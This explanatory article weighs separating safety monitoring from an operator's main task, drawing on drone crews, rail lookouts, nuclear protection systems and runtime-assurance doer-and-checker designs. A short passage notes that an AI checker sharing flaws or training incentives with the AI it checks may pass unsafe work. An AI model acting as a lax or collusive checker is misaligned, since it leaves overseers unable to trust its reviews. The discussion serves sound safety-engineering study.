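# Separating safety-critical functions from an operator's main task in AI-assisted systems

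## What it means to separate a safety function from the main task

When people or computers do dangerous work, someone or something must also watch for danger. Whoever designs the work must decide whether to give that task to the person or machine doing the job or to a different one. The US Army faced this decision in the early 2000s, when it flew two models of reconnaissance drone, the Hunter and the Shadow, with a crew of four. *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) describes how the crew divided its duties. A mission commander, who might sit at another base, led the crew, and an external pilot handled takeoff and landing. The vehicle operator flew the drone, watched its systems for abnormal readings and tried to correct any fault. The payload operator steered the camera, searched the pictures for targets, reported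 them to mission command and asked the vehicle operator to change course for a better view.

The Army intended to merge those two jobs. It also wanted the one remaining operator to control several vehicles at once because it had too few trained pilots for the drones it hoped to fly (Wickens and Dixon, 2002, *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*).

The two jobs involve three functions. Control means keeping the aircraft on course and changing course when the mission requires it. Targeting means finding and identifying things on the ground. Monitoring means watching the aircraft for signs that something has gone wrong. In the 2003 crew, one person already handled both control and monitoring, so no post was reserved for safety. Merging the two jobs would have added targeting, a demanding visual task, to the duties of the person responsible for noticing system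 failures.

### Main task and safety function

The main task is the work a person or component is there to do, such as flying, driving, operating a plant or finding targets. A safety function is meant to detect a dangerous state, or to prevent or stop the harm it would cause. The vehicle operator's main task was flying, and watching the system readings was a safety function.

The definition separates a safety function from the main task by purpose. Flying a reconnaissance drone is safety-critical because bad flying can destroy the aircraft, but people fly the drone to see what is on the ground. Sometimes one physical process serves both purposes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) lists control of reactivity (the rate at which the chain reaction grows or dies away) as one of the three fundamental safety functions of a nuclear power plant, along with cooling the radioactive material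 and confining it. Operators also adjust reactivity to make more or less electricity.

European lawmakers drew a similar line in the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of the European Parliament and Council dated 8 July 2026. It amends the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Those duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to a summary by the European Parliament. The law firm DLA Piper explains that, under the new wording, a component fulfils a safety function if its makers intend it to protect people or property from harm or to reduce the danger to them. Systems that serve only convenience, performance or general assistance fall outside the high-risk class, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The legal term "safety component" is wider than "safety function". In the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's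 *AI Act Documents*, it also covers any component whose failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose, but purpose is what matters when deciding who should watch for danger.

Bundling means giving the main task and one or more safety functions to the same person or component. Separation means giving a safety function to a different person or component, with its own attention, information, equipment or authority.

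### Three kinds of bundle

The merged drone operator is the plainest case of one person having several functions. This is a problem because the functions can all require attention at the same moment. A target appears, the drone has to circle it, and a system reading drifts out of range while the operator is still zooming the camera. Bundling duties in a job description is a much milder problem. Writing for the Army's recruiting command in June, Holman (2026) described a new specialty, 15X, whose soldiers build, maintain, plan for and operate drones. A soldier who repairs an aircraft on Monday and flies it on Tuesday has a lot to learn, but the repair does not compete with the flight for attention.

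One AI component can also perform several functions. Fury Orchestrator, made by the company Scout AI, coordinates fleets of drones and ground vehicles. According to the trade outlet NextGen Defense, the software verifies a mission plan, assigns each vehicle a role, tracks the vehicles' progress, adjusts their tasks and produces a report for commanders afterwards. Software does not get tired or distracted as an operator does, but a single wrong assumption about the terrain could affect the plan, the check on the plan, the monitoring and the report, and nothing outside the system would catch the error.

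In the remaining kind, one person supervises an AI while doing other work. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays a November 2026 Department of War announcement about the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets a single operator direct unmanned vehicles of different types. The operator states what the fleet should achieve, and the software turns that into tasks for the vehicles. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, insists that the human "always maintains a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why." This monitoring duty falls to the person who is also running the mission.

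Targeting is moving in the same direction. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that the Army has tested software that picks out hidden or camouflaged targets from drones. If such software takes over the search, part of the payload operator's job becomes checking what the software has found. Whether the operator is a separate check on the software in practice, and not just on an organisation chart, depends on how much attention the rest of the job leaves for checking.

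### What can be separated

Separation comes in degrees, because a safety function can share at least five things with the main task or have them separately: attention, information, equipment, authority to stop the work, and incentives. An invented example shows how a function can share some of these but not others.

A small factory heats solvent in a tank. Ana runs the burner and tries to finish as many batches as she can. The solvent may catch fire above 90 degrees, so she also watches the temperature gauge. The owner worries that Ana will miss a rise while she is dealing with a delivery, and hires Ben only to watch the gauge and call out a warning. Ben is a dedicated monitor, a person whose only duty is to watch for danger and to warn or intervene, so his attention is separate from Ana's.

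Little else is separate. Ben and Ana read the same gauge, so if the needle sticks at 80, they both see 80. The owner buys Ben his own thermometer, which gives him separate information, but a blown fuse can still blank both instruments because they share a power supply. Running Ben's thermometer on a battery separates the equipment too.

Some weeks later Ben's thermometer shows 95 and he shouts. Ana looks at her own gauge, decides that his is faulty and carries on. Ben can warn her but can't stop her, so the owner installs a valve beside his chair that cuts off the gas. Ben now has the authority to stop her, but he hesitates to use it because his bonus, like Ana's, depends on the number of batches. The owner then pays him a flat wage instead, so he no longer has a reason to hope that the reading is wrong.

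The owner could have stopped at any of these steps and truthfully claimed to have a separate safety monitor, but the claim would have meant something different each time. So it helps to ask exactly what a design separates.

Suppose the owner replaces Ben with an automatic cut-off that has its own sensor and valve. This is a doer-and-checker design, in which one component acts and a second can block, correct or replace its output. Engineers apply a stricter test to such equipment than most organisations apply to people. The IAEA calls equipment independent only if other equipment can neither disable it by failing nor disturb it by operating, and if it still works amid the effects of the event it is meant to handle. A cut-off with its own battery may meet the first condition. If its cable runs across the top of the burner, it fails the second, because the fire would destroy the cable when the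 cut-off is needed.

If Ana and Ben are both AI models, the same list applies with some changes. Two copies of one model can work on separate inputs, so that neither crowds out the other's work, and one copy can have the power to block the other. But they still share any flaws from their training. Their training objective is the closest equivalent to an incentive, and a checker that was rewarded in training for finished tasks may pass work it should stop.

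Organisations separate safety from the main task in some respects but not others. The U.S. Army's *FMI 3-04.155* (2006), an interim field manual on drone operations, makes the vehicle operator "the final authority on the safe operation and security" of the aircraft. It also makes an air mission commander responsible for the safe conduct of all flight operations, with power to take immediate corrective action. The vehicle operator and the payload operator belong to the same occupational specialty, 15W, whose duties include both flying the aircraft and operating its sensors. The two crew members therefore shared a common pool of skills, but each attended to a different task, and the one flying had the final say on safe operation. A single operator doing both jobs would have the same authority but less attention to give to safety.

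### How bundled and separate designs fail

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's attention, relative to how much attention the person can supply. According to Wickens and colleagues, performance holds steady until demand exceeds supply, then falls. An overloaded operator may also focus on a single task and return to the others later than their importance warrants, which Wickens and Dixon call cognitive tunneling.

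People with too little to do have a different problem. They become worse at detecting rare signals the longer they keep watch. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, commonly begins within the first half hour. It is a greater risk for Ben, who spends most of his shifts looking at a normal temperature, than for Ana.

Automation complacency occurs when a person who has come to expect an automated system to work checks it less well. The expectation is usually reasonable, since the system works most of the time. But as a result, people can supervise a reliable machine less attentively than an unreliable one.

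A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes two or more components fail, defeating the protection that duplication was meant to give. In *Nuclear Energy Agency’s Consensus Position on the Common Cause Failure*, Garcia gives examples from digital control systems in nuclear plants: similar inputs can trigger the same software fault in several channels at once, or one faulty channel can pass corrupted data to the others. Garcia names diversity as the primary defence against shared design faults, meaning that the components differ enough for one cause not to disable them all.

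### Three positions and four questions

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what to build. Some would separate the functions by giving the safety function to a person or component that does not also have the main task. This provides an outside check on whoever does the main task, in case they are busy, mistaken or badly motivated. Others would keep one operator and use automation to reduce the workload, because they think good displays, alarms and autopilots can free enough attention for one person to do both jobs. A third group distrusts added layers of any kind, human or technical, because each brings new faults and misunderstandings and may lead everyone else to take less care.

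This disagreement is partly about cost and how much risk is acceptable, but much of it is about four questions of fact.

If one operator with good automation can fly, find targets and notice failures about as well as two people, separating the roles brings little benefit for the cost of a second salary. If the operator gets worse at noticing failures when the main task gets hard, combining the roles saves that salary but reduces safety. The answer may well differ between a quiet flight and a crowded one.

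Freeing a monitor from the main task gives them time to look for errors, but it may also leave them bored, poorly informed about the goals of whoever is doing it, or reluctant to interrupt. The case for a human monitor needs evidence that errors were caught and stopped in time, not only that someone was watching.

How much a separate checker improves safety depends on whether it fails independently of the doer. Suppose the doer makes a dangerous error once in 100 operations and the checker misses one dangerous error in 100. If the two failures are independent, harm gets through once in 10,000 operations. If whatever misleads the doer always misleads the checker too, harm gets through once in 100, and the checker adds expense and confidence without making the system safer. Real designs fall somewhere between these figures, and people disagree about where.

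**Can an AI check itself?** A model that could reliably find the faults in its own output would make a second component unnecessary for many purposes. If it tends to approve its own mistakes, the check has to come from a different model, a conventional program with fixed rules, or a person. Each choice raises the other questions again, since a second model may share the first one's faults and a human reviewer may stop checking.

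## The case for keeping safety functions separate

Supporters of separation argue that even a conscientious operator will neglect the safety function when it is most needed, because the main task needs attention all day while the safety function needs it rarely and without notice. They also argue that a fault in the controller should not disable the protection as well, and that engineers can often verify a simple checker even when they cannot verify the complex system it checks. Regulators and engineers have acted on all of these arguments, though usually with exceptions.

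### Why the main task wins

Workers who enter a sewer or a tank may encounter toxic gas or too little oxygen, which can affect their behaviour before they realise anything is wrong. In the United States, an attendant therefore stands outside the more dangerous of these spaces. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require the attendant to keep an exact count of the people inside, stay in contact with them, watch conditions inside and outside the space, and summon rescuers if needed. The attendant may not take on any duty that might interfere with monitoring and protecting the people inside.

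Even when someone inside collapses, an attendant may go in to attempt a rescue only with the right training and equipment, and only after another attendant has taken over outside. Otherwise nobody would be left at the entrance to notice a second casualty.

Attendants must order everyone out if they detect a prohibited condition, see signs of exposure in a worker's behaviour or notice a danger outside the space. They must also do so if they can no longer carry out all their duties effectively. So the loss of monitoring is a reason to stop the work, even if the air is fine.

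The ban covers only conflicting duties. OSHA (2000), the US workplace safety agency, accepted in a letter that an attendant could help a rescue team from outside the space, as long as this did not interfere with monitoring. Under one of the sample programmes attached to the rule, an employer needs no attendant if mechanical ventilation alone can keep the space safe.

Railway lookouts work under a stricter rule. They protect groups of track workers where trains are still running, and the regulation in the eCFR requires them to give "full attention" to detecting trains and warning of them. They may have no other duties while they do this, even duties that don't conflict. The rule is this strict because each worker must be able to reach an agreed place of safety at least 15 seconds before a train at the line's top permitted speed could arrive. If workers need another ten seconds to put down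 their tools and step clear, the lookout must warn them when a train traveling at 60 miles an hour is still 2,200 feet away. The train covers that distance in 25 seconds, so a lookout who spends half a minute helping to lift a rail could miss its entire approach.

NTSB's *Watchman/Lookout*, a safety alert from the US accident investigation board, warns of this failure, in which a lookout with divided attention may give the warning too late. The alert also notes that a lookout does nothing to keep trains out of the work area. Other methods in the same federal rules do, for example by locking a switch so that no train can enter. The lookout's attention is kept separate from the work, but the lookout has no authority over the train, so protection depends on the workers hearing the warning and moving. A NASA rail-safety newsletter also recommends rotating lookouts as a precaution against the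 vigilance decrement.

These rules are good evidence of what regulators concluded, but weaker evidence that the regulators were right. Neither text includes a measurement of how much worse a lookout or attendant performs when they also have other duties. Arguments about who may monitor a sedated patient have the same gap, and filling it requires experiments and accident records.

### Which roles can one person combine?

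A ban on conflicting duties is only useful if people can tell which duties conflict. Researchers in urban search and rescue, where teams send robots into places too dangerous for people, have a technique for this called viewpoint-oriented cognitive work analysis. Cognitive work analysis is an established way of working out what a job requires of the people who do it. In the viewpoint-oriented version, researchers focus on what each team member has to perceive, and use this to decide which roles the team can safely merge and which it can hand to a machine. They aim for a ratio of people to robots that keeps the team, bystanders and robots as safe as possible without wasting staff.

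An analyst applying the method to the Army's drone crew would first ask where each operator has to look. Flying the aircraft and watching its systems both depend largely on the aircraft's own instruments, so it makes some sense to give both tasks to the vehicle operator. Searching for targets depends on the camera picture, so a vehicle operator who also did the searching would need to look in two places at once. Better screens might bring the two views closer, but they would not make a difficult picture quicker to search.

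*Best Practices In Human Operation Of Robotic/Unmanned Vehicles*, a review of advice on how many people a robot needs, also begins its recommendations with a team of able operators who each perform a specific role. A designer who starts there has to show that each merger of roles is safe, rather than starting with a single operator and having to show that each extra person is worth paying for. When the evidence is this weak, the starting point could easily change which crew the designer chooses.

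### Protection that survives a fault in the controller

For machines, the main reason to keep safety functions separate is that one fault could otherwise both cause an emergency and disable the response to it.

Nuclear engineers distinguish the control system, which keeps a reactor operating as its operators want, from the protection system, which detects dangerous conditions and starts the safety equipment automatically. General Design Criterion 24, part of the US licensing rules in the eCFR, requires designers to separate the two. The protection system must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence when any single control component fails, or when a component that both systems share fails or is out of service.

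When control and protection systems share a sensor, a single fault can both create a hazard and weaken the protection against it. In a simplified design, a reactor has three pressure sensors, and the protection system shuts it down when at least two read high. To save money, the designers let the control system use one of these sensors too. That sensor sticks at a low reading, so the control system raises the pressure. The protection system has only two working sensors left, and both must read high for it to act. If either also stuck low, the reactor would not shut down.

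The design breaks the rules because under Criterion 21 no single failure may cause the loss of the protection function, and Criterion 24 requires this to remain true after the shared sensor has failed. A fourth sensor would solve the problem, because three would still work after the shared one stuck, and any two of those could shut the reactor down. Criterion 24 therefore allows some sharing, but the designer must add extra equipment.

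The neighbouring criteria cover other ways the protection system might fail along with everything else. Designers must use different types of component or different principles of operation as far as is practical. The protection system must also fail into a safe state, or another state shown to be acceptable, if it loses power or is disconnected. Criterion 25 requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits after any single malfunction of the equipment that controls the chain reaction, such as the accidental withdrawal of control rods, so designers have to treat that equipment as a possible cause of an accident.

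Chemical plants and refineries have a similar arrangement. One system runs the process, and a safety instrumented system brings the plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. The safety system usually has its own sensors, logic and valves. According to IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the international standard IEC 61511 sets requirements for the safety system from specification through maintenance, so that people can rely on it to reach or maintain a safe state.

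The 61508 Association (2023), an industry group, gives five reasons for normally keeping the safety system apart from process control under this standard. One, which the nuclear engineers also give, is that separation reduces the failures that could affect both systems. Most of the others concern plant maintenance. Engineers can change and test the control system more freely, validate the safety system more easily and do less analysis overall. Separation also helps security, because a change to the control system's functions or data does not alter the safety system. These other reasons would still have some force if the two systems never failed together, because a plant may adjust its control software many times, and each adjustment is much less worrying if it cannot affect the equipment that prevents an explosion.

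Real plants do not always separate safety functions so cleanly. Kenexis, a safety consultancy, says in a podcast summary that clause 11.2 of IEC 61511 starts "backpedaling" on separation immediately, and describes the "messy reality" of safety and non-safety functions that share a logic solver, the computer that decides when to act. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, requires separation in large power reactors, but an accident at a non-power facility, such as a research reactor, would do much less harm. The NRC bases part of its guidance for these facilities on the principle that most of them can pose an acceptably small risk to the public without separating reactor protection from other subsystems.

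### Checks by someone who did not do the work

Separate equipment can still fail together if the same engineer makes the same mistake in both designs. The federal quality-assurance rules for nuclear plants, also in the eCFR, address this by requiring someone other than the original designer to check a safety-related design. They also bar people from inspecting their own work. The design checker may work for the same organisation as the designer.

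A separate safety function needs some protection from management. People who perform quality assurance must have enough authority to identify problems and get them fixed, and "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations." In the solvent factory, paying Ben a flat wage instead of by the batch would give him this independence.

The EU's AI Act extends the principle to decisions that people make with the help of AI. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification systems, which can identify a person by, for example, comparing a face on camera with a database. An organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU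 or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, since police and border agencies are among the most likely users. The Digital Omnibus postponed the start of the duty to 2 December 2027.

The two checkers may still study the same blurred photograph, much as Ana and Ben at first read the same gauge.

### How a doer and checker works

The verification argument bears most directly on AI. In commercial aviation, designers must show that an aircraft meets strict safety requirements for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is roughly 114,000 years, so nobody can establish such a low failure rate by flying a new controller and counting its mistakes. Engineers have to analyse the design instead, which is very hard if the controller is a large neural network.

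Runtime assurance avoids part of this problem by checking each command while the system is running. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) describe the general design in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A primary controller, the doer, proposes commands aimed at performance. A monitor tests whether each command would keep the system safe, and a backup controller replaces or modifies any that would not. The doer may be a person, a conventional program or an AI.

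To test a command, the monitor needs a definition of safety that accounts for future states. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but it can no longer stop in time. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the smaller safe set, which engineers often call the safety envelope. A system that starts in the safe set can remain there indefinitely under the right control.

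The Simplex architecture is a version of runtime assurance that switches between two complete controllers, a high-performance one and a simpler backup. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives its rule as follows:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted next state is in } C_S \\ u_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

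Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the doer's command, $u_b$ is the backup's command, $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command that reaches the machine, and $C_S$ is the safe set.

A made-up example shows how the rule works. A car is approaching a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so it needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres to stop. The monitor checks a command every tenth of a second, during which the car travels two metres. At 30 metres from the wall, the doer proposes to hold its speed. This would leave the car 28 metres away, with enough room to stop, so the monitor passes the command unchanged. At 28 metres, it passes the same command again. At 26 metres, holding speed would leave only 24 metres, too little room to stop. The monitor rejects the command, the backup applies full braking, and the car stops one metre from the wall.

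The monitor has to act while the car is still in the safe set. If it waited until the doer's command had taken the car out of that set, the backup would take over too late to help.

The calculation uses the car's position, speed and brakes. It does not depend on how the doer chose its command, whether with ten lines of code or a billion learned parameters. This independence is the main argument for a separate checker. Hobbs and colleagues argue that verifying the safety mechanism is generally simpler because engineers can ignore the doer's performance goals. Verification does not get harder as the doer becomes more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it each time the doer changes. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the doer, and say runtime assurance should add to this confidence, not replace it.

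Full braking is a crude response when light braking would be enough. Another class of designs, called active set invariance filters, changes the doer's command only as much as safety requires. Such a filter might slow the car slightly at an earlier point and otherwise let the doer drive.

In May 2016, a runtime assurance system called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System saved a student pilot over Arizona. According to Hobbs and colleagues, he passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, told him three times by radio to recover. A recorded voice in the cockpit called out "altitude" and then told him to pull up. The instructor and the warning system had both detected the danger, but they could only alert the pilot, who was unconscious.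 At about the time of the third radio call, the collision avoidance system took control, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The rescue shows why supporters of separation care about authority as well as attention. The instructor was a trained pilot with a clear view and no significant distraction, but he could not have saved the aircraft. A single rescue cannot show how often the system works, or how often it takes control without good reason.

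The backup controller can also be difficult to verify, especially if it needs to be more capable than a car's brakes. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that run-time checks can replace proving the backup safe beforehand. In one case study, neural networks control groups of F-16s and sometimes issue unsafe commands, yet the architecture provably prevents collisions. This gives designers a wider choice of backups, but the run-time checks matter even more because neither controller has its own safety proof.

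### The checker must cover every dangerous failure

All these designs depend on the checker recognising and stopping every type of dangerous failure by the doer. If it misses one type, that failure can still cause harm, however rigorously engineers have verified the checker.

Some gaps come from the monitor's model of the world. In the car example, the model assumed that brakes work equally well on every road. On ice the stopping distance might be several times longer, and the monitor would keep approving commands after it was too late to stop. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee based on a model becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. Engineers can allow for uncertainty by making the safe set smaller, but the monitor will then interrupt the doer more often.

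Other gaps come from what designers chose to count as danger. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that earlier checkers focus on immediate safety, meaning that the vehicle avoids collisions, stays on the road and makes only feasible manoeuvres. A vehicle could pass every such check and still drive into a restricted area, or use up so much of its budget that it cannot complete its route. The proposed framework therefore checks whether a high-level command leaves the mission achievable. Whether a failed mission counts as a safety problem depends on the mission, but it does when an ambulance carrying a patient runs out of charge.

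Estimating the charge in an electric car's battery is a small, concrete test of the coverage condition. The car cannot measure the charge directly. Older estimators count the current flowing in and out, or combine voltage readings with physical models. An AI estimator can learn the battery's more complicated behaviour from data. If it underestimates the charge, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and, in extreme cases, go into thermal runaway, where heat speeds up the reactions that produce it.

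In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) put a simpler, non-AI monitor beside the AI estimator. The monitor reads the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the estimate to prevent thermal runaway. In normal operation, the car benefits from the AI's better performance. When the AI fails, the monitor either provides a cruder service or just keeps the system safe. The monitor is simple enough to build and test to a high standard, so engineers can assign it the strictest safety requirements.

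But the monitor handles only some of the estimator's faults. A simple range check will catch a reported charge of 140%, but it will miss an estimate stuck at 60% while the battery continues to charge, because 60% is a plausible value. The estimate can also drift by a fixed amount or swing up and down. Skoglund and colleagues therefore leave some responsibility for detecting such faults with the AI part of the system, which needs its own safety process and tests. For example, they propose feeding the AI disturbed sensor readings to see how much less accurate its estimates become.

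According to the paper, the monitor must be able to intervene in all the complex component's failure modes, or the complex component will keep some of the safety requirements. The component does keep some in the paper's battery example, so the engineers still have to examine the neural network that the monitor was supposed to let them treat as a black box.

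## The case for one operator or one system supported by automation

When someone other than the operator handles a safety function, that person needs information the operator already has. In the solvent factory, a reading of 85 degrees is normal near the end of a batch but alarming two minutes after Ana lights the burner. Ana knows when she lit it, but Ben has to ask her or rely on a schedule that became inaccurate when the delivery arrived. People who prefer to keep the functions together would spend Ben's salary on a clearer gauge for Ana, an alarm at 88 degrees and a burner that regulates itself.

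### What one operator knows

Someone who runs a process learns things that are not in the readings. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control rooms, describes operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. By the time they took over, they had already made predictions and decisions they could use later in the shift. Two people who split the job have to keep passing this knowledge to each other, and some of it gets lost.

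An operator who controls a process by hand also tends to notice when the readings they are using behave strangely. But Bainbridge adds that they may be poor at noticing changes in other readings, so this helps only with dangers that show up in the main task. Someone steering a drone would probably notice that it was slow to turn, but might miss a gradual fall in oil pressure.

Combining safety functions with the main task can also make responsibility clearer. In the Army's drone crews, the vehicle operator and the mission commander both had authority over safety. If they disagreed about whether to turn back, they had to settle it in flight, whereas an operator working alone can simply turn back.

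Staff are also expensive. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the NRC, cites an estimate that labour makes up well over half the cost of operating and maintaining a typical nuclear plant. Designers of small modular reactors hope to compete by using more automation and fewer people. Sometimes there are not enough qualified people to hire. The Army had too few trained pilots for the drones it wanted to fly, and a drone cannot protect anyone if it is grounded for lack of a second operator.

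These advantages matter little if one person cannot do the combined job. The case for bundling therefore depends on automation removing enough of the work, and some evidence suggests it can. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, compared levels of automation in rail signalling. Participants reported less workload at higher levels, during both normal running and disruption, and their performance varied least at the highest level. The researchers thought a middle level might provide much of the benefit more cheaply.

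*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) comes closer to the merged drone job, because one pilot handled tracking, monitoring and targeting. Tracking error was higher when the pilot did everything by hand than under either of two levels of automation. At the partial level, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to fire. Pilots responded faster to the monitoring task at this level than under full automation, even though they had more of the targeting to do. Simulator experiments on the Army's drone jobs also found that an autopilot helped.

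### Airliners, drones and cars

*Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) describes two ways to fly large airliners with fewer pilots on duty. The research project behind the report, carried out for the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), consulted the manufacturers Airbus, Dassault and Embraer. In extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are on board, but one rests during the cruise while the other flies. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is on board for the whole flight.

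The first of these is easier to defend because only it keeps a second pilot on board. Airlines now carry extra pilots on very long flights so that the crew can take turns resting. If one pilot could fly alone while the other rested, two pilots could cover a longer flight. Supporters can point out that cruise is usually the quietest part of a flight, that the autopilot does most of the flying, and that the resting pilot can come back if something goes wrong. But a pilot woken by an emergency returns without the feel for the situation that Bainbridge's operators came in early to get. EASA's study concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show the arrangement to be as safe as having two pilots on duty.

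Drone operators want one person to oversee several aircraft. The small-drone rules that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted in 2016 required a waiver for one person to fly more than one drone at a time. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Under the proposal, drones would largely fly themselves, and a "flight coordinator" would oversee them instead of steering. Someone who isn't steering has more attention for additional drones, at least while all of them are working normally. But one person could not give full attention to two emergencies at once, so the number of drones that one person can safely oversee depends on how often the drones need help and for how long.

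Makers of self-driving cars face a similar choice when designing their software. In the older design, one module identifies the objects around the car, another predicts where they will go and a third plans a route. Developers such as Wayve and Tesla instead train a single end-to-end model that turns camera images into a path or driving commands.

The main argument for a single system is that information gets lost between modules. If a woman is standing at the kerb looking at her phone, a perception module might report only a pedestrian's position and a speed of zero. The planner receives no information about the phone unless an engineer thought to include it in the report. An end-to-end model can use anything in the image that helps it drive well. Its developers can also train the whole system on the quality of the driving, whereas a separate perception module might give a parked bicycle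 on the far pavement as much weight as the woman.

But an engineer can no longer check the report between modules to find out whether the car failed to detect the woman or detected her and wrongly predicted what she would do. The end-to-end argument is also mostly about the main task. A developer could accept all of it and still put a simple emergency brake with its own radar after the model, as in the doer-and-checker designs. The brake would lose information at the boundary, but it needs much less, because it only has to detect that something is in the way. The argument supports bundling a safety function only if that function needs as much information about the scene as driving does, for example to slow down before the woman steps into the road.

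### Dividing work between people and machines

Function allocation is the designer's term for deciding which tasks go to people and which go to machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what each does better. O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction* gives part of the list. People are better at exercising judgement, reasoning inductively and recalling the relevant parts of what they learned long ago. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly and reasoning deductively. A designer assigns each function to whichever is better at it.

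Fitts lists go out of date as machines improve. They also treat each function separately. O'Hara and Higgins point out that the lists leave out what happens when one person is responsible for several functions at once, and how that person will stay in practice for tasks they must take over when the automation fails. A Fitts list might give both target recognition and fault diagnosis to the drone operator, since both need judgement, without showing that the operator might have to do them at the same time.

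In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not. An NRC scheme for computerised procedures, which O'Hara and Higgins reproduce, has four levels. For the solvent tank, the manual level might mean that Ana reads the gauge and turns the burner down herself. At the advisory level, a computer would suggest turning it down. At the shared level, she and the computer would each do part of the job, and at the automatic level the computer would do it all.

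Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguished types of function as well as levels of automation. Under their model, a designer could heavily automate information gathering and leave the decision to a person, roughly as partial automation did in the targeting experiment. They also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity." If a computer takes over the burner, Ana's new job is to watch the computer.

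### Automation that adapts to the workload

With a fixed level of automation, the operator may have too little to do on a quiet flight and too much on a busy one. Adaptive automation changes the level during the task. When a target appears, the system might take over steering the drone and checking its fuel, then return both jobs to the operator once the search is over. In principle this addresses both overload and boredom, so it is probably the best technical answer that supporters of a single operator have.

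The system needs some trigger for the change. Operators generally prefer to give the command themselves, because then nothing happens without their knowledge. But giving the command is one more task, and they need help most when they are busiest. The system can instead wait until performance drops, but then help arrives after the trouble has started. Or it can try to detect overload from signals such as brain activity or heart rate. O'Hara and Higgins warn that these signals can change fast and pick up noise when the operator moves. If a signal hovers near the threshold, the automation might keep switching on and off.

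O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved performance. It worked better when it helped to gather information or carry out actions than when it took on analysis and decisions. It tended to reduce operators' workload compared with no automation, but increase it compared with automation that never changed. Some studies found that it improved operators' situation awareness, or knowledge of what was going on, but others did not.

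For a safety function, it matters most whether the operator notices when the automation fails. O'Hara and Higgins found only one study that specifically tested how adaptive automation affects this, a 1996 flight simulation by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel while the automation monitored the engines. Some participants had to monitor the engines themselves from time to time, while others had the automation do it throughout. When the automation later failed, monitoring was about 66% better after a period of doing it by hand.

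That is a large gain from a simple change. In one version, the handover followed a fixed timetable and needed no measure of workload. However, the participants were not professional pilots, and most of the studies in the review used simple desktop simulations and students with little training. According to the review, a change of level can also interrupt operators and leave them unsure which jobs are currently theirs. If this leaves neither the operator nor the computer monitoring an engine in an emergency, the result may be worse than if the operator had monitored it badly.

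### Bainbridge's objection

Bainbridge argued that automation tends to take away the easy parts of a job and leave the hard ones. Designers automate what they know how to automate, often because they regard people as unreliable. The operator does the rest, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it can't handle a situation.

Neither of these suits a person who no longer runs the process. An experienced operator can bring a plant smoothly to a new setting with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Skills fade without use, so after months of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. Operators also usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than ordinary running. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned to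 run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge cites the vigilance decrement and concludes that an alarm has to detect rare abnormalities, which leaves open who would notice if the alarm failed. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The problem is worse when a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator does, then asks the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task."

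Automation can also hide a developing fault. If the burner slowly clogs, the controller opens the gas valve a little further each hour to keep the temperature at 80 degrees. Ana sees a steady needle until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer compensate. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to monitor the things they control for unusual movements, and to fail in an obvious way.

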